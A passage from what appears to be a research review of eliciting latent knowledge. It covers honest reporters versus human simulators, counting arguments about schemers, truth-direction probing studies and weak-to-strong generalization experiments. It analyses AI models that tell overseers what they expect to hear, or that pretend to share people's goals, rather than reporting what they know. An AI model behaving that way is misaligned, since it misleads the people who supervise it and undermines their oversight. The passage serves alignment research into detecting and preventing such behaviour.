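That only makes the two reporters need the same number of bits. To favor honesty, Christiano would add questions that an ordinary labeler gets wrong but that a more careful process gets right by using extra recordings, several people and help from AI. An imitating reporter would then have to copy the careful process, not the ordinary labeler, to fit the data. Christiano supposed that this would take 2,000 bits, 1,000 more than the honest model. He called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

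Hubinger found several ways to break the scheme. The most serious exploits the fact that a model can impose any condition on the second stage by using the bits needed to describe that condition. A dishonest model could require its world model to predict one part of each input from another, instead of requiring the outputs to agree. Most of the world model, including its knowledge of language, then takes few additional bits to describe, so the honest output can save almost no more.

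Hubinger's fix was to check the condition on all possible inputs, not just those in the dataset. But people don't understand every possible input, so the outputs should have to agree only where the simulated person ought to understand the question. The second stage can then meet the condition by filling in a person who understands nothing, which Hubinger called the "rocks for brains" problem, so the honest output again doesn't make the model easier for training to find.

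If reuse does favor the simulator, these failures of a proposed fix suggest that it would be hard to design a correction for that bias. They don't show that ordinary training finds the simulator.

### What a wrong label is worth

So far, we have assumed that every label is correct. Incorrect labels give the simulator an advantage, which we can measure using description length. A reporter's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it plus the number needed to record the labels given its predictions. If a reporter gives a label probability p, recording that label takes log₂(1/p) bits.

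Suppose a dataset has 10,000 yes/no labels and 100 of them are wrong. An honest reporter that treats the errors as noise should put a probability of 99% on the label matching the truth. Each of the 9,900 correct labels then costs log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits. Each wrong label costs log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.64 bits. The total is

9,900 × 0.0145 + 100 × 6.64 ≈ 808 bits.

A simulator that predicts every error with certainty needs no bits to encode the labels. It therefore needs fewer bits in total than the translator if its machinery takes fewer than 808 extra bits.

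Many errors are slips, however, and a simulator can't predict those. If it can predict only 10 of the 100 errors, it has to encode the other 90 as noise, which takes about 741 bits and reduces its saving to about 67 bits.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Errors the simulator foresees | Simulator's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 808 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 67 bits |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 15 bits |
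| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | about 6,700 bits |

Astral Codex Ten presents the problem as one of logic, since after a single wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits the data perfectly, but "say what the questioner believes" does. That one error gives the second rule, the simulator, an advantage of only about 15 bits, which even a small bias toward honesty would outweigh. But the advantage grows with the data, while the number of bits needed to specify the simulator's machinery stays the same. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* therefore warns that if developers keep collecting data and never deal with the mistakes, training will end up with the simulator, however good its inductive bias.

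How much this matters depends on how much more machinery one reporter needs than the other. With Christiano's made-up figures, the simulator takes 9,000 fewer bits than the translator, so training would favor it even without the errors. If the translator instead took 500 fewer bits, training would favor the simulator when all 100 errors were predictable and the translator when only 10 were.

Reporters other than a full simulator can also save bits by predicting errors. Suppose the 10 predictable errors all come from one misconception, such as the belief that a green light means the alarm is on. A direct translator with a single exception for green lights would save the same 67 bits, and the exception might take very few bits to describe. That reporter would be wrong about the light but still honest about the diamond.

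### Do models treat errors as noise?

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a related question by training small language models from scratch on math problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would assign 50% probability to the correct solution and 50% in total to all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce.

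With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share. With errors that all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. It fell to between 43% and 45% in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, that learned from data in which one digit of the problem determined the wrong answer. This might only mean that the larger models were less sure of the arithmetic. In the model for which Krestnikov reports the direct comparison, the correct solution still beat the specific wrong answer in the data by about 65 to 35.

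This broadly supports the calculation's assumption that training partly filters out unpredictable errors and learns predictable ones. It gives less support to counting the bits needed to describe a rule, because the correct solution's share did not rise when the false rule was more complicated. The share was 51.9% against a rule that stored 4 constants and 51.3% against one that stored 64. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that models prefer truth in proportion to the length of the false rule's description.

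Half of the solutions in these experiments were wrong, a far higher share than in a careful dataset. The models also saw a correct solution to each problem alongside the wrong one. When Krestnikov had a consistent false rule supply 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. So a model should usually favor the correct answers when only a few labelers hold a misconception, but when all of them share it, the labels contain no correct answers to outweigh it. Researchers can measure how much a model copies labelers' errors more directly by training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. Training on human approval also introduces its own predictable errors.

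### Careful labels and many speakers

A skeptic can argue that good data contains very few predictable errors, and Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. Developers could also look for the few examples with an unusually large effect on the reporter and relabel or remove them. ARC thought that even an error rate of one in a billion labels might be achievable with enough care and paranoia.

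Ordinary training data is nowhere near that clean. It also rewards predicting people even when no labels are false. When a model learns to reproduce example answers, it has to predict their content, their wording and what they leave out. ARC points out that any such arbitrary choice gives the simulator a lower loss than an honest reporter that words things differently. A model could use what it knows about people to choose the words and what it knows about the world to choose the content, but the loss doesn't require it to keep the two separate.

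The skeptic also argues that a language model is unlikely to come out of pretraining, its initial training on text, as a simulator of one particular evaluator. The training text comes from a huge number of people who disagree with each other, so no single evaluator's beliefs could explain it.

Later training can still select one kind of writer, since picking one out of a million takes only about 20 bits. People who write example answers under shared instructions are also much more uniform than people who write on the internet. In a case like the SmartVault, the simulator would also have to work out what the evaluator could see, which would make it harder for training to find. The variety of speakers is therefore a good reason to doubt that the simulator is there from the start, but a weaker reason to think that later training won't find it.

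### Counting the bad reporters

Some people expect training to produce a bad reporter mainly because so many bad reporters are possible. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In this case, very few reporters are honest on every question, while an enormous number answer the training questions correctly but get others wrong.

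*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a similar argument that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that pretend to share people's goals. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalized to problems it hadn't seen. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, which leaves 19,999^99,999,008 ways to answer the problems outside the training set. The share of these that gets even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

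Training avoids bad solutions even though they exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those of networks that ordinary training finds.

Hubinger and others answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. Training adjusts parameters, and a simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one, so if we count settings, we should expect networks to generalize. One reply called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a short description leaves more bits free to take any value.

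Good evidence supports this correction. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that wide networks with random parameters almost always compute yes/no rules from an exponentially small subset of all possible rules. These rules are simple in that many input bits usually have to change before the answer does.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of parameter space around a trained network in which behavior stays almost the same. For a small language model, they estimated the chance that random parameters would produce its behavior at about one in 10^360,000,000. They also found that a poisoned image classifier, which generalized badly, occupied less volume than a normal one. A smaller volume corresponds to a longer description, so the poisoned classifier was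 also more complex. Their estimates may be far from the true volumes, but the ranking is what a simplicity bias predicts.

None of this shows which reporter is simpler. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) observes that "generalizing well" depends on which answers the test counts as correct, not only on the training set. If the correct answer is whatever a person would say, a human simulator generalizes perfectly. The "banana" example and a network's success at adding new numbers are evidence only against reporters that fail arbitrarily, not against one that consistently says what people believe.

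Belrose and Pope also argue that networks are biased against long chains of reasoning, because a deep network behaves like a collection of shallower ones. One of the replies makes the related point that deception takes extra computation, because a model has to track both the truth and its cover story. This could favor the direct translator, since the predictor has to track the truth anyway. But language models practice predicting what people will say more than anything else, so the extra computation may be small.

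The replies also mention an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI played a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to go for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, it learned to go for the coin. A small number of correctly labeled cases in which people would normally be fooled might push a reporter toward honesty in the same way. But a few percent of cases in which the labelers themselves were fooled could equally push it toward imitating them.

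## How pretrained models represent truth

How hard a direct translator is to learn depends on how much of it training has to build. If a pretrained language model already represents which statements are true, a reporter only has to read that feature and answer accordingly. This is probably the most concrete reason to expect honesty by default, and researchers can look inside models to check whether they have such a feature.

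### Why salience matters

A feature is salient if light training picks it up easily. Suppose a model's activations contain two features, one for whether a statement is true and one for whether people believe it. Each is +1 or −1, but the truth feature shifts the activations three times as far. A developer trains a linear readout, starting from zero, on questions where the two features always agree.

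Each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to its strength, so a truth feature three times as strong as the belief feature gets three times the weight. It also has three times the effect per unit of weight, which gives it nine times as much influence on the answer. On a later question where people are wrong, the readout follows the truth. If the belief feature were stronger, the same training would produce a human simulator.

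Tracking truth helps a model predict text, because accurate statements tend to appear near other accurate statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows a one-layer toy model learning to track truth. The model memorized individual facts within a few training steps. Over a longer period, it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this explanation.

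The same pressure could also produce features that track what an author believes. A document whose author holds one popular misconception probably contains others, so tracking what kind of person is writing helps a model predict the text. The claim that models report what they know by default therefore requires truth to be more salient in the model than similar features such as author belief, not just present.

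### Contrast-Consistent Search

Early evidence that truth is salient came from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to answer yes/no questions using only a model's activations, without any labels and without looking at the model's own answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. It works as follows:

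1. Write out each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other is false.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this normalization, the probe would mostly detect the last word.
4. Train a probe that converts each activation into a probability p that the statement is true.
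5. Average p for the "Yes" version with 1 − p for the "No" version, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

If x⁺ is the "Yes" version and x⁻ is the "No" version, the loss for one pair is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term of the loss measures consistency by penalizing a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing one of the two probabilities toward zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

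This formula doesn't use the right answers. It also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so in their tests Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate.

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on most of the data. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (zero-shot prompting) and correcting for their bias toward one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the trained probe.

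A gain of four points is small, and CCS is now mainly of historical interest, but it matters here because of how easily it worked. It sometimes did well with a single pair of statements, although this varied a lot between datasets. Principal component analysis (PCA), an even simpler method that finds the direction along which the data vary most, reached 70.1% when applied to the differences between paired activations. So on these datasets, something close to truth was often among the most prominent differences between the two versions of a question.

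Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have known answers that it failed to report. However, a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on the models' behavior, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate errors.

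### Truth as a direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested three sizes of the Llama 2 language model on simple statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger models, the activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. A line from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones gives a "truth direction", and a probe can classify a new statement by how far along that line its activation falls.

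Such a probe might detect only whether text is likely. Negated statements help to test this, because after "The city of Paris is not in" a model gives the highest probability to "France", which would make the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63. Probes trained to recognize likely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, so the models represented something about truth beyond likelihood.

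The directions also carried over between topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Scale seemed to help. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true "larger than" statements and true "smaller than" statements lay at opposite ends of a line, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they lay at the same end.

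Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use this direction. They gave each model false statements about Spanish words, shifted its activations along a truth direction learned from statements about cities, and had it label each statement true or false. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 meant no change and 1 meant the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. The shift scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the larger one.

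This is better evidence for the default claim than a probe's accuracy, because it links the feature to the model's answers. But it is still ambiguous, because shifting activations along a direction learned from merely likely text scored 0.70 and 0.68, even though probes based on that direction were poor at recognizing truth. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this result.

### How far one direction reaches

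A truth direction learned from one kind of statement is useful to a reporter only if it also works on other kinds. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in the 70B model trained to follow instructions. They conclude that earlier failures on negation came from weak models, not from the probes. A probe can beat chance and still make many errors, but the trend suggests that more capable models have a more unified notion of truth, which favors the default claim.

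They also checked that the direction came from pretraining and not from fitting the probes. In a model with random parameters, probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the pretrained model. Probes trained on simple statements also did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on exam and trivia questions.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that probes trained on simple statements did worse on statements that take more steps to judge. The main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A probe trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list contained five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model had usable information about the longer lists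 that the direction learned from the shorter ones mostly didn't capture.

Arithmetic showed a similar decline. Probes trained on expressions with two operations stayed below 0.65 on expressions with three. This failure may reflect ignorance rather than dishonesty, because the model had to judge each expression without writing down intermediate steps and may not have worked out the answer.

How well a probe generalizes also depends on the layer it reads. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on ordinary city statements classified those statements almost perfectly but got almost all negated statements wrong. In the middle layers, it did well on both. A reporter that reads early activations could therefore learn a feature that matches truth only on its training questions.

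Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model whether a statement is correct changes the direction. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost unrelated. But the question made the model's representation of truth more uniform across some tasks. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it. The second figure is probably more relevant, since a reporter always answers a question.

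These results fit a proposal in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that models contain many truth directions, some specific to one domain and some fully general. Training a probe on several domains together can find a general direction even when a probe trained on one domain fails on another. The paper also reports earlier findings that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on unfamiliar data, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets gave robust results. Developers train models on a wide range of questions, so the failures of narrowly trained probes may make ordinary training look worse than it is.

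### A short list of candidates

Even a fully general direction might represent what people believe. Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, expected this problem and thought that researchers could solve it. He reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features should obey, so a search for features that obey them would produce a short list, which researchers could check one by one. He expected the list to include both the model's own view and "what a human would say". Narrowing even 1,024 candidates down to one would take only 10 bits of further information.

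Burns suggested separating the model's own view from the feature that represents what a human would believe by using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. On these questions, the human feature should give a probability of about 50%, while the model's own view should be close to 0% or 100%. This would work for questions that people know they can't answer. It wouldn't work directly on the SmartVault's hard cases, because a person looking at a flawless image of the diamond is confident that it's there, and wrong.

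Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, doubt that a model would contain only a few truth-like features. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth.

They also prove that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. Like ARC's counterexamples, the proof doesn't show that a simple probe can compute the property or that training would find such a probe.

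Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Three unsupervised methods (CCS, PCA and clustering) fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. PCA and clustering reliably detected the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

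In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. This looks very much like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might have detected only whether two words matched, because Alice's opinion and the proposed answer both used the word "positive" or "negative".

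Another experiment avoided this problem by never giving Alice's opinion on the test item. Alice had to name the topic of a text, and earlier examples showed her answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods still mostly gave the correct topic.

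Unlike all of this, ordinary training uses labels. In the same experiments, a probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout. Training on labels easily rules out tracking "Banana", because the word has nothing to do with the right answer, but it can't rule out tracking the beliefs of the people who wrote the labels.

### Harder tests in 2026

Unsupervised methods have improved a great deal since CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) describes an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. It was competitive with training on human labels for math, for judging helpfulness and for questions about common misconceptions. The result on misconceptions is the most encouraging for the default claim, because popular belief and truth differ on those questions.

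*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test datasets are too convenient. In those datasets, no feature is more salient than truth, true and false items are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages and tested several methods on pretrained versions of Llama 3.1.

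Some of the methods used prompts. In "bootstrapped" prompting, the model labels a set of examples, then labels them again with its first labels included in the prompt. Earlier work found this about as accurate as Wen and colleagues' algorithm, with much less compute. Other methods used probes, including CCS and PCA. An easy-to-hard probe was trained on labeled comparisons between numbers and then tested on the harder task, which makes it a small version of the naive training strategy.

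For the first challenge, Canavan and colleagues added features that compete with the right answer but have no relation to it:

| Task | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct solution to a math problem | A professor endorses one answer | Most methods lose more than 10 percentage points |
| Same | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most methods stay within 5 points |
| Same | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stay within 2 points |
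| Judge whether a political statement is accurate | Its political leaning | All methods except groups of PCA probes follow the leaning more than the facts |
| Judge whether a comment is sexually explicit | Its toxicity | All methods except bootstrapped prompting follow toxicity about as much or more |

The damage was therefore greater when the competing feature was probably more prominent to the model. The prompts in the last two tasks stated clearly what to judge, but this usually didn't help. The easy-to-hard probe also followed political leaning. It had learned from correct labels on easy questions, but these didn't protect it from a distraction that appeared only in the hard ones.

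The second challenge was unbalanced data. Someone looking for rare misbehavior by an AI will have mostly examples of good behavior. If every claim in the training set is true, "Yes" is always the right ending, and subtracting the average "Yes" activation can also remove the information about truth. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse on math when all the training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, when all the solutions were incorrect, they did at least as well as with balanced data.

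A more realistic task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Unsupervised methods did poorly on this task even with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to irrelevant features such as answer length.

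The third challenge mixed math solutions with claims about political questions that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in a method's scores came from the math. A method that treats the two groups equally would get 50%, and an ideal method would get close to 100%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some whose AUROC on the math was above 0.8.

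The methods failed for different reasons. CCS learned to separate math questions from political ones, while bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. The second failure is worrying for a reporter because the model treated one group's opinions as facts without any sign of doubt.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, but neither worked reliably on any of the three challenges. One combined many probes, in the hope that some would track truth. The other combined unsupervised methods with labeled easy examples, either by training one probe on both or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. The clearest success was on political statements, where the groups of PCA probes did not follow political leaning. The same approach failed on the comments about toxicity and sexual content.

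They also tested the more elaborate normalization from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). It was meant to fix a problem with CCS, whose normalization removes the most salient difference between paired statements, even though the next most salient one may not be knowledge. The new normalization did not noticeably improve accuracy when a professor endorsed one of the answers.

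These experiments count against the idea that truth is always the most salient feature. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning (adjusting the model's own parameters) or let the models reason in writing. Fine-tuning on varied labeled questions would rule out many of the distractions that caused these methods to go wrong.

### From a truth direction to an honest reporter

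A truth direction makes the direct translator much less complex, at least for simple statements, because the translator no longer has to learn what the words mean. If the model already has one direction for whether a sentence is true and another for whether people believe it, specifying either one takes about the same number of bits, so training favors the more salient direction.

But that advantage can disappear with more training. Suppose the truth feature in the linear readout is again three times as strong as the belief feature, and people's false beliefs led them to mislabel 1% of the questions. Early in training, the truth feature has almost nine times as much influence, so the readout answers the mislabeled questions truthfully, contradicting their labels. Because the belief feature fits every label, further training keeps moving weight toward it. With no penalty on large weights,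 the readout eventually approaches one that ignores the truth feature altogether. Salience therefore supports honesty best when training is light or the labels contain very few predictable errors.

A model can have a truth direction and still give false answers. Bao and colleagues sampled trivia answers from a model, and 55.29% were correct. A probe accepted about 80% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe rejected roughly 35% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones. The model had often written answers that its own activations indicated were doubtful. This was partly because the answers were random samples and not the model's best guesses, but the example still shows that pretraining alone doesn't tie a model's answers to its truth direction, so later training has to do that.

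The direction may also not represent truth at all. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, and Marks and Tegmark admit that their simple statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". Questions about misconceptions can separate truth from popular opinion, but not from the opinion of the well-informed people who supplied the answers. Better tests use models trained to give false answers, or strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, where experimenters know the correct answers to questions the supervisor gets wrong.

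The evidence is weakest for knowledge that no person has put into words. Burns and colleagues note that their method needs a model that can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it. Training encourages this somewhat in language models, since it helps them predict the next sentence. The SmartVault's predictor learns from camera footage and never has to judge a sentence. It could represent the diamond's exact location without having any feature for the truth of "the diamond is in the room", and a reporter would then have to learn the whole translation from that representation into language from its training examples.

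## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

To tell a direct translator from a human simulator, experimenters need questions that people get wrong, but they usually can't grade the answers, since they would get those questions wrong themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by replacing the human labelers with a small language model. The small model makes many mistakes, but the experimenters have the correct answers, so they can check whether a stronger model trained on its labels repeats those mistakes.

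The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then have it label the other half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This model is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which shows roughly what the student could have achieved.

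Training rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. A student that predicts the supervisor's answer to every question, the equivalent of a human simulator, would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. A student that uses the labels only to work out what the task is, and then answers from its own knowledge, would come much closer to the ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization means the student does better than its supervisor.

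### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a model's accuracy on test questions. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A perfect copy of the supervisor has a PGR of 0, and a student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

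A student with a PGR of 0.5 can still be copying many of its supervisor's mistakes. In this example, the supervisor gets 40 of every 100 questions wrong and the student gets 25 wrong. If these are yes/no questions and the supervisor also got those 25 wrong, the student has repeated more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

PGR is also an imperfect measure of whether a model reports what it knows. The ceiling model may learn something new from its correct labels, so a student with a PGR below 1 isn't necessarily failing to report knowledge it had. The supervisor also learned from correct labels, and may teach the student things it didn't know. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates whether a student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor at 70% because each model knows things the other doesn't. Some of the gain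 may therefore come from combining the two models' knowledge rather than drawing out what the student already knew.

### Results on language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The 22 language datasets covered topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes/no questions. In the chess puzzles, a model saw the moves so far and had to give the best next move. In reward modeling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and the data came from the training of ChatGPT. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning.

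| Task | PGR from ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

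Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, although they weren't trained to correct the labels. This is good evidence that a strong pretrained model doesn't simply become a copy of its supervisor, but much weaker evidence that it will report everything it knows. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human-level supervision would not be enough to align superhuman models.

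Reward modeling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. The experiments also measured only accuracy on ordinary examples. Burns and colleagues didn't train a chatbot against the resulting reward models, so a planner that searches for a reward model's mistakes could do worse than these figures suggest.

In chess, students trained on labels from very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The large model had learned from many recorded games and could already solve some puzzles, but training on bad labels made it solve fewer. In these cases, ordinary training taught a model to give worse answers than it could, which the default claim says usually won't happen.

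Different remedies worked on different tasks. For chess, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. For reward modeling, they first trained the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, good and bad, without showing it the human ratings, and PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. This fits their earlier suspicion that pretrained models don't represent the quality of a reply very saliently.

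The experiments also gave some direct evidence that training on flawed labels made the right answers more salient, meaning easier to read from the model's activations. On a set of language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original large model's activations and 78% accurate after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the model on correct labels instead gave 82% accuracy. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student's activations contained better information than its answers did.

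### The confidence loss

A student that is confident of an answer may be right even when the label disagrees. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the student for keeping to its confident answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)).

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question x, f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits a target. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, and from 0 to 0.5 for the others, over the first fifth of training.

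This is equivalent to training the student on a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the supervisor gives it 0.3, and α is 0.75. If the student's 0.8 rounds up to 1, the training target is

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825.

Ordinary training would have pulled the student down toward 0.3, but the confidence loss pushes it slightly further toward "yes".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost all of the ceiling model's performance. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it didn't help on every dataset. It also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded up, which relied on about half of the answers being "yes". Burns and colleagues found that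 this adjustment mattered in only a few settings, but it would be hard to apply to open-ended answers.

The confidence loss is still a simple change, so its success supports the weak form of the default claim, which allows for modest care. But it works only if the student's confident answers are mostly correct. If the correct answer is "yes", and the student gives it a probability of 0.2 while the supervisor gives it 0.7, the target becomes 0.175 and the loss reinforces the student's mistake. It would also reinforce a human simulator's confident answers.

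*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies cases like this, in which the strong model is confidently wrong about examples in the weak model's blind spots. It covers four training pipelines on two preference datasets and suggests that unusually large variation in the strong model's confidence could be an early warning.

The gains may also be much smaller on preference data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on one preference dataset and tests them on another. Using weak labels instead of correct ones lowered an ordinary student's accuracy on the new data by 1.15 points. A confidence-based method reduced this drop only to 1.05 points, while a method called ANCHOR reduced it to 0.23. Much of ANCHOR's remaining shortfall came from the change of dataset, so it also appeared in students trained on correct labels.

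### How much the student copies

Given unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly will have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues used limited data and trained for only one or two passes on the language and preference tasks, but the student still began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. If they stopped training at the best point, which they could identify only by checking the correct answers, PGR on the language tasks was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end. The linear readout with truth and belief features followed the same pattern.

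Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. The confidence loss reduced this copying considerably.

The most encouraging result for the default claim is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. This is somewhat surprising, since a larger network has more capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

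### Supervisors with artificial errors

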